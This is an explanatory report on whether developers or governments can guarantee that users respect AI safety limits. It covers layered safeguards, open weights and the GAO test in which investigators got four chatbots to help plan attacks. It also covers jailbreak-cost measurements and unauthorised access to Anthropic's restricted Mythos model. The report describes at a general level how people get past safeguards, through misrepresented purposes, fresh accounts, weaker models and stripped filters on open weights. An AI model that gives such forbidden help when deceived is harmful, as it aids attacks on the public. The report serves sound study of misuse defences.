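# Can developers or governments guarantee that every user respects the safety limits on advanced AI?

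## What a guarantee would require, and who could give it

The companies that build advanced AI models set rules about what people may do with them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, lists terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get round the company's own protections among the uses of ChatGPT that it may prohibit. Companies also increasingly decide who may use their strongest models, and governments have begun to take part in that decision. Both kinds of rule are safety limits, whether a company or a government sets them. A safeguard is anything that enforces a limit, such as training that makes the model refuse, software that blocks a request, an identity check or a ban. Whether users respect a limit depends on its safeguards and on who operates them.

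Most people use hosted versions of the strongest models, sending text to and receiving text from servers that belong to the developer or its partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone may download, run and modify them.

### One request on a hosted model

Suppose an employee of a software firm asks an AI assistant for help breaking into another company's network. The firm built the assistant on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which it rents through Amazon's cloud.

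Some controls apply before the employee types anything. Terms of use restrain people who intend to follow them and give the company grounds to ban those who don't. The company may also limit a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 as generally available and Claude Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company may also check users' identities. Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that it would ask for a passport or similar document before granting "certain capabilities", according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. An outside firm, Persona, runs the check, and users get several tries because blurry photos and expired documents cause many failures,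 according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Passing the check confirms a user's name, but that user may still misuse the model.

Once the request arrives, developers can screen it with a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company runs several at once, each looking for one type of harm, and that when one flags something, the system can quietly add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether.

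If the request gets through, the next safeguard is the model's own training. Developers show a model many examples of requests it should decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats it as an open question whether this training can be made reliable. A second classifier may then check the answer before the employee sees it.

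All of these filters work on text, but many limits depend on the user's purpose. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns its public-sector customers that existing protections cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need. For example, a police analyst reviewing threats works with much the same words as the person who wrote them. So even a classifier that interpreted every sentence correctly would let some forbidden uses through and block some permitted ones.

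Monitoring continues after the model answers. Anthropic's software summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries together, because some misuse looks harmless one message at a time. This requires stored records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping traffic for 30 days to connect activity across time and accounts, a change it defends in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations and trained staff read them in context. If staff find a serious enough violation, the company disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

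In the example, though, Anthropic trained the model's refusals but does not hold all of these controls. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review what a classifier flags, and that it does not share the stored text with the model's developer. Amazon can also suspend the software firm's access. The firm is responsible for whatever its users type, and it may be the only party that knows who the employee is.

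The division is still changing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic's new programme will let business customers keep the monitoring data in their own storage, under their own encryption keys. Until the programme reaches eligible customers, Anthropic retains none of their data from Fable 5 and 5.1. If Anthropic needs records for the reasons it gives, its detection of misuse over time must be weaker for those customers until then.

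Governments act on the companies that handle a user's request rather than handling it themselves. They can use laws, orders or contracts to require those companies to check users' identities, exclude a class of users or switch off a model.

### What remains after a download

Give the same employee a copy of the weights and most of this path disappears.

| Point of control | Who holds it on a hosted model | Once the user holds the weights |
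|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Developer and cloud host; the business customer for its own users | A licence may remain, but nobody sees whether the user keeps to it |
| Account and identity checks | Whoever provides the access | Gone |
| Trained refusals | Developer | Still in the weights, but the user can train them away |
| Classifiers | Developer or cloud host | Gone, unless the user chooses to run them |
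| Monitoring | Developer, cloud host or business customer | Gone |
| Account bans | Developer, cloud host or business customer | Gone, since there is no account |

Filters and standing instructions are software wrapped around the model. Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse* that a user who runs the model privately can often disable them by changing a few lines of code. The developer can also no longer reliably see how people modify or use the model. A government can order a company to close an account, but to stop a private copy it must first find the person who has it.

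### The strict meaning of "guarantee"

A guarantee that every user respects a limit would fail if even one person got past the limit once, on any available model.

No developer can give such a guarantee, because each controls only its own models. Even if Claude's safeguards were flawless, a user could try a competitor's model. A government can regulate every developer under its law, but it can't as easily control foreign developers or copies of models that people have already downloaded. At present, no single party controls everything the strict guarantee would require.

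Hardly any safety measure meets this standard, and nobody demands it of locks or airport scanners. It is also unnecessary for most misuse. If a safeguard stops nearly all spam, for example, the remainder is a nuisance. But Clifford notes that with sufficiently powerful models, a single case of misuse, such as a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. For harms of that size, an assurance that misuse will be rare should not be mistaken for a guarantee that it will never happen.

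Developers offer the first. OpenAI claims in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its model Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and Anthropic has said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make the most careful version of such a claim in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, borrowed from fields like aviation, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. Theirs covers a hypothetical developer that uses refusals, identity checks, classifiers, bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and daily repairs.

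They measure safeguards in time. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each tester needs. The central equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

P_with(r/Q + E(r)) = P_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests a person needs answered, Q is how many they could make per day on an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time they spend evading safeguards. P is the chance that the harmful project succeeds after a given amount of time, with or without safeguards. If a project would take 30 days on an unprotected model and evasion adds 60, the person has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

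In this model, safeguards delay success without making it impossible. The expected yearly harm is a × D × ∫P(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of projects begun each year, D is the damage from one success and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep going. A longer delay reduces this harm because few people will keep going long enough to succeed, but the harm reaches zero only if nobody will.

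The calculation also covers only people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It assumes that the developer can respond within a month if a universal jailbreak appears, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In one simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak, so a response within a month was soon enough. Clymer and colleagues concede that the approach suits slow projects, and they leave harms that need only a few requests, or a few days, as an open problem.

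### Two calculations, and what they leave out

Because any single safeguard can fail, developers use several imperfect ones together, so that others may still work when one fails. This approach is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each miss one attempt in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one attempt in a thousand.

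A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts does not guarantee that none will succeed. If 1,000 independent attempts are made, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 10,000 attempts, a success is almost certain. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the safeguard could miss only about one attempt in 100,000.

The 99.9% is an illustration, and nobody has a trustworthy real figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names the lack of evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. The available test results measure narrower things. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests consist of jailbreak attempts, unlike ordinary traffic, and further safeguards apply when the model fails to refuse.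 Bengio and colleagues found that, on models released up to July 2025, attackers using one family of attacks succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. If the tries had been independent, each would have had roughly a 7% chance of success.

The biggest simplification in the calculation is that it treats the attempts as independent, which they probably were not. Someone who learns from each failure can choose a better next attempt, so the odds can improve with practice. Someone who repeats a hopeless prompt a thousand times may get nowhere. And once a person finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, thousands of later attempts succeed by the same method. The true chance could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

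Layers raise the same difficulty. In *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, an Anthropic spokesperson says that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". But Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several. If one prompt defeats all three layers in the example, the combined miss rate is closer to one in ten than one in a thousand.

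Bans and monitoring lower the chance of a success by cutting the number of attempts. Suppose the developer closes an account after ten tries. One account then has about a 1% chance of a success instead of 63%. But a person who can open 100 accounts has 1,000 tries again, which brings the chance back to 63%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that defences that track a user work only if the provider can tie activity to a stable identifier such as an account, and that stronger identity or payment checks would make throwaway accounts harder to set up. Clymer and colleagues count a ban as added time. If each new account takes a day to set up, 1,000 attempts take 100 days, and the developer may have repaired the weakness by then.

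Bans also come after a violation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. This is evidence that OpenAI enforces its rules, and also that people had broken them before it acted.

The second calculation concerns the other half of the strict definition, "any available model". Suppose ten comparable models each have a 95% chance of holding against a determined user. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. But developers use similar training methods, so a weakness in one model may well exist in another. If all ten always held or failed together, the chance of a failure would drop to 5%.

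Real models also differ widely in how secure they are. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models in July 2026 and found that the cost of defeating their safeguards differed more than a hundredfold. A user who can choose will choose the weakest model, and the chance that at least one model fails is at least as high as the chance that the weakest one does. If one of the ten is a capable open-weight model, the strength of the other nine hardly affects the result.

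### Four kinds of people who may not comply

Some users accept the terms but lie about who they are or what they want, opening accounts under false names or disguising forbidden requests as innocent ones. Developers use trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring largely to catch them. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, but experts cited by The Spokesman-Review say that the volume of activity and companies' reluctance to shut out legitimate customers limit monitoring.

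Identity checks do little to stop someone from using a stolen account, because the rightful owner has already passed them. A thief who copies an unpublished model's weights has the same control over the model as someone who downloads published weights.

Users don't have to defeat a model's safeguards if they can switch to another model with weaker safeguards or different limits, or to one they can run themselves. How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. An unguarded model that cannot do the dangerous task adds little danger. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, so a user refused by the best model may just switch to an open-weight model about as capable as the previous year's best.

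People with authority over the developer don't need to trick it. A government can reject the developer's terms, threaten its business or order it to change who gets access, and the developer's safeguards don't protect against orders given to the developer itself. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes, in part, that no outside actor seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A government that wants a use the developer forbids may have both the motive and the ability.

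## Federal investigators test the limits of four public chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get each to help plan an attack inside the United States. GAO, Congress's auditor, normally reviews government programmes, not commercial products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four chatbots supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

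The companies forbid this use. The investigators typed requests into products that anyone can buy, without stealing an account, altering a model or using any official authority over the developers.

### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked for the audit as the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms, according to MeriTalk (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that investigators tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer products at the time.

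GAO and its internal experts chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill or injure many people, and sabotage of the power grid intended to hurt the economy. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran one test per platform. The companies did not know about the tests. GAO calls the products Platforms A to D in the detailed results, so readers cannot tell which company's chatbot produced which plan. It also withheld its prompts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, describes a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish.

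Investigators checked the plans by doing their own research, visiting sites and interviewing experts. Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had read the explosives instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. GAO modified some of its checks and left some instructions untested for safety reasons. It judged the plans "largely viable" but stressed that it had assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

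The plans contained mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations", or invented information. But only the bombing plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. His remark could be true of the explosives instructions, but not of the bombing plans as a whole.

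According to MeriTalk, investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The tests show that each chatbot gave forbidden help, but it is harder to tell how much of each finished plan came from the chatbot.

### Refusals, deletions and a late suspension

The investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms. Scripps News reports in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that both chatbots in the bombing scenario refused at first but later supplied what the investigators wanted. One chatbot in the grid scenario refused to explain how to get the necessary materials, then explained it. GAO attributes the investigators' success to common bypass techniques.

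After the chatbots had answered, two companies' systems removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. A third company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Deleting text from a chat does not remove copies the user has already made, and the suspension came too late to keep the information from the investigator.

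Late detection could still be useful, because a person with a plan must obtain materials and travel. That may take days or weeks, and a company that notices the conversation in that time could alert the police. *A Weak First Lock* argues that how much a weak chatbot safeguard matters depends on the other defences behind it, most of which Homeland Security News Wire considers unfinished. GAO's tests ended with the plans, so they did not measure those defences.

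SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, varies its moderation by account, so its safeguards may have been less strict with the investigators. It told GAO that paid accounts in the United States, like those the investigators used, carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. That may well be true on average, but an American planning a domestic attack could buy the same subscription and would then face the same relaxed checks.

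In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues use an equation that counts the time a user spends evading safeguards as a delay to a harmful project, and GAO's 12-hour figure can be put into it. The 12-hour limit covers each whole test, including the time the chatbots spent on useful answers, so evasion took less than half a day. If a project would take 30 days with an unprotected model, half a day of evasion moves the same chance of success from day 30 to day 30.5, which is hardly a deterrent. The delay could be longer for someone who is less skilled than the investigators, or who has to return many times and loses accounts. GAO cautions that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

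### Four successes in four attempts

Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and could not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed with all three points.

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of how often a method works. If the true success rate on a platform were only 5%, investigators would still succeed on their first try one time in twenty, so a single success cannot rule out a rate that low by the usual 95% standard. Pooling the tests gives a stronger result only if all four platforms shared the same success rate, and there is no good reason to think they did, because they ran different models and faced different scenarios. If they did share a rate p, the chance of four successes in a row would be p⁴, which falls below 5% when p is less than about 47%, so the investigators' methods would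 work roughly half the time or more.

These objections matter when judging how risky a chatbot is or which company has the best safeguards, but much less when judging whether safety limits can be guaranteed. A single successful attempt to get past the limits disproves a guarantee, and GAO's investigators succeeded four times. Anthropic accepted in its letter to GAO that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

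Anthropic also said that it could not verify GAO's findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them and improve its safeguards. GAO had a good reason to keep its prompts out of a public report, since other people could have copied them. Without them, however, outside researchers cannot check whether another tester would get the same result, or whether a company has since fixed the weakness.

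### OpenAI's count of 325 responses

In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and rerun the underlying requests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI identified three original responses that fell short of its policies and said Astra refused the prompts behind them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO's report does not independently verify OpenAI's assessment.

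If those three were among the 325, about 0.9% of ChatGPT's responses broke OpenAI's policies. GAO still counted the test as a failure of the safeguards because investigators obtained information that could be used in an attack. A person planning a bombing can ignore a hundred refusals if one answer is useful.

Walsh described a similar conversation with an unnamed company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company had told GAO that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh granted that this was almost a demonstration of the safeguards, but pointed out that GAO had still obtained what it wanted.

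OpenAI's re-run is some evidence of progress, since a model that still answered the old prompts would clearly have a problem. But it is an easier test than the original because it replays a fixed set of prompts. When the old model refused, investigators tried something else, and they would presumably do the same with Astra. A better comparison would give new investigators the same scenario and another 12 hours with Astra.

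OpenAI also complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT did ultimately provide information that could be used in an attack. OpenAI's complaint is fair about how much the chatbot helped, but it is a weak defence of the safeguards because OpenAI's own count includes responses that its policies did not allow.

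### The other companies' replies

All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests. Google noted that GAO had used earlier models and said it expects users to follow its policy against generating content that enables dangerous activities. SpaceXAI described changes to its models' training and its moderation that would "significantly raise the barrier" to such content. Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any single protection can be defeated and therefore uses several. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the tests took place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

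In these replies, no company claims that the investigators would fail today. A higher barrier and more layers should lower the risk, and may have lowered it a good deal. GAO's results can't show whether they did, because the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and the companies released new models in the meantime. Most public audits of this kind will have the same problem, because by the time an agency has run its tests, consulted experts, collected the companies' comments and removed the dangerous details, the companies can usually say that the tested version is out of date. Only repeated tests could show whether newer versions hold up better.

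GAO made no recommendations to the companies because it usually directs them to federal agencies. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans early hearings on AI safety and wants legislation.

### What Walsh meant by "control"

In an interview that GAO published with the report, Walsh concluded that the chatbots are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, FedScoop reports. He did not mean that the chatbots had started to act independently. He told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us", and that the danger lies in AI making it easier for people to harm each other.

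The companies can decide what their rules forbid, suspend accounts and withdraw a model altogether. But they cannot make the model follow the rules in every conversation with someone trying to get around them, or check beforehand how it will respond to every possible wording. In GAO's tests, investigators got the forbidden answers within a day, even though the companies had trained their models to withhold them and added further safeguards.

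Walsh gave two reasons for this. The companies sell assistants, which try to help whoever is using them, and he believes that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". The second reason is slightly overstated, because the chatbots refused many of GAO's requests and so can recognise some malicious ones. But most of their evidence about a user's motive comes from the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, requires them to refuse when "the available context indicates illicit intent", even if the same information would be acceptable in another context. A user who lies well can hide that intent, so a model can follow the instruction correctly and still help someone with a malicious purpose.

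A company could rely less on users' stated reasons by refusing certain information to everyone. This would work best for information that few people need and badly for explosives or power grids, because engineers, emergency planners and students ask many of the same questions as attackers. Refusing all of them would make the product much less useful, and the company would probably lose some of those customers to a competitor.

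### Weaker competitors and stronger safeguards

GAO's results cannot be used to compare companies, but Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, made such a comparison in July 2026. They found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and remains unknown for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which they found no universal jailbreak.

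Only the lowest of these costs matters to a user who is free to switch models. Suppose that defeating the safeguards costs $6,000 on each of three models and $58 on a fourth. The average is about $4,500, but a user who compares models pays $58. If the three stronger developers double the cost on their models to $12,000, the average rises to about $9,000, but that user still pays $58. Their work does protect their own models against misuse, and it may discourage people who never think of trying another one.

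The argument depends on the cheaper model being able to do the task. It probably can for the kind of planning GAO tested. All four platforms produced usable information, so a user would not have needed to switch.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the latest Claude and GPT models, although GAO had succeeded against Claude and ChatGPT a few months earlier. Improved safeguards may partly explain the difference, but the two tests also set different standards. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse, and they left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. GAO's investigators needed only a single plan and had hours to adjust their approach, so a model can do well in Timm and colleagues' test and still fail GAO's. Failing to find a bypass is also weaker evidence than finding one,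 and Amazon did find one in Fable 5.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that bypassing their safeguards takes more effort than it used to. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. The institute also reported finding weaknesses in every system it had tested.

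An ordinary user would not necessarily need the same number of hours. The institute's testers are specialists, and developers sometimes give them access that no customer has. In a 2025 exercise on biological safeguards, OpenAI let them use versions of its models without some of the guardrails, read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switch off individual protections during testing. An outsider without that help might take much longer than seven hours, or might give up. But if one person finds a jailbreak and publishes it, others can use it without repeating the work.

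The improvement may also be uneven. Timm and colleagues note that developers have put most of their effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they infer that models with weak safeguards in those areas probably have weak safeguards elsewhere too. But a company that has made its biological safeguards forty times harder to defeat may still have done much less about other kinds of attack, and neither of GAO's scenarios involved biology. So the institute's figure and GAO's 12 hours can both be accurate. Safeguards have become much stronger in at least one area, but a determined user could still get past those on four leading products within a day.

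### How much a successful bypass gives

Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had not measured uplift. GAO had no baseline because it did not give anyone the same task with only an ordinary search engine. GAO replied that such a comparison would have value, but that it had not set out to measure how much time a chatbot saves.

This answer is in tension with GAO's summary, in which GAO concedes that the information was not new but says that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured only how long the work took with chatbots. Its comparison may well be right, since chatbots collect and combine scattered information quickly. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the same investigators, with their experience and a search engine, would have needed months, a week or two days.

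A proper test would randomly assign similar people to do the same task with or without AI, and have judges score the results without knowing who had used it. Hong and colleagues ran a similar biology trial, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus.

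In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The groups were about equal in size, so the difference was roughly four people versus five. The models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, so a model that answers biology questions well does not necessarily make its users good at biology. Much laboratory work consists of handling materials and noticing when something has gone wrong, and a written answer can only partly substitute for practice.

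The result is weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all, because so few people in either group succeeded that a trial of this size could miss a substantial effect. If AI actually doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant. Their pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit.

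The trial also doesn't settle the question for later models, because participants used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released several more capable generations. A newer model might give better advice when an experiment fails, or interpret a photograph of a result more accurately. Users may also have become better at asking for help. Only another trial with newer models could show whether any of this would raise the completion rate.

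Hong and colleagues also measured a different kind of help, counting a success when a person had carried out physical work, whereas GAO stopped at a plan. Someone who gets a plan from a chatbot still has to act on it, and the laboratory results suggest that many novices would fail at that stage. The comparison is loose, though, because producing a virus takes far more skill than many other violent acts. A low success rate in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how many people could carry out a simpler attack.

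Walsh drew the same distinction between planning and acting when he told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user. He expects this distinction to matter less as companies sell more agents, AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. In his example, an agent may one day book the holiday that a chatbot helps plan. In cybersecurity, he said, agents are already "doing the thing". Software can perform most of the steps in an attack on a computer network, so a user who gets past a capable model's safeguards may need much less skill to carry one out.

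## Claude Mythos Preview: a model released only to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws largely by itself. Instead of selling it to the public, Anthropic gave access only to a few dozen organisations it had chosen, an approach called a restricted release. In GAO's tests, the companies' safeguards could use little information beyond what unknown users typed. A developer that restricts a release can find out who its users are before giving them access, but it then depends on those users, and everyone who works for them, not to share that access.

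### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic was concerned about the model's skill at breaking into computers. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that in testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) across every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working exploits, which use a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete exploits the next morning.

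That anecdote comes from the company selling the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla had to repair the flaws itself, so its count is better evidence than Anthropic's claims, though it doesn't show how many of the 271 an attacker could have used.

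Anthropic could not easily remove the dangerous skill. *Claude Project Glasswing* describes it as a direct result of the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software, which also makes the model useful to programmers. Anthropic did not trust its filters either. A security team looking for a flaw in its own software asks for much the same help as an intruder, which makes harmful requests hard to filter. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had built.

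### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its aim was to let the organisations behind widely used software find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

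Members were to use the model for defensive security work. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits towards the cost. Members could reach the model through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

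By then the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws now took longer than finding them. This weakens the head start, because an attacker who also finds a flaw can use it until it is fixed.

### Unauthorised access on the first day

Two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

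One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that connection and information leaked from another company. It apparently did not need to break into Anthropic's own systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this member's credentials, whereas The Next Web reports only that the person appears to have helped, at least in part.

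Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that vendor. It did not say who was involved, when the access began or what the group did with the model.

The rest of the account comes from the group's side. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named, and the group also gave its reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access in April, but weaker evidence that the access began on the first day, and it can't show how the group used the model at other times. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity, kept to harmless tasks and attempted no cyberattacks. That may well be true, but people who have got into a restricted system have an obvious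 reason to describe their use as harmless. Anthropic's or the vendor's records could settle the matter.

While the investigation was still open, Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the full scope of the access and the vendor's identity were unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

If the group's account is right, the restriction failed on its first day, and the group still had access two weeks later. It may have kept that access because its requests were harmless, so a classifier that looks for dangerous requests would not have flagged them. The group broke a rule about who may use the model, and to enforce that rule Anthropic needed to know who was behind each login, including logins at other companies.

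People whom Anthropic had never approved could use the model, regardless of whose security failed. The Next Web calls the incident a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over the model, which matters for deciding who should fix the problem.

The restriction still kept the number of users small, and access by a few curious people is a much lower risk than access by any paying customer. But David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, the model has "already been breached by China". The incident makes his claim more plausible, because a state could also recruit or deceive a contractor, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had done so.

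### How OpenAI restricts part of a model

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it released the model to the public and restricted only its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. At launch, the public version helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems but refused to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

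OpenAI first gave the full abilities to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. Anthropic had named its launch partners, so outsiders could at least judge its choice.

Other security professionals must apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which has two levels of access called Blue and Red. Applicants may have to prove their identity and describe their organisation and planned defensive work. OpenAI then considers the risk and how much the applicant could improve other people's security. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) adds that the company monitors members and requires them to make legal statements about how they will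 use the models. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device.

In late November 2026, the levels worked as follows for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research.

| Access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | None |
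| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | Fewer refusals | Only with a separate approval |

The levels can differ greatly. In August OpenAI tested how often its models would complete requests for advanced cyber work, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for Red members, completed 95%. Blue access removed the filters around Sol, which helped with more routine security work, but Sol's own training still made it refuse nearly every request in this test. A thief could therefore have got help with almost all of these requests by stealing a Red account, but very few by stealing a Blue one.

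OpenAI has added further checks for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to selected Red members in November. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that requests sent from customers' own software must come from approved networks by default. The company also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and it limits some requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, even for approved users.

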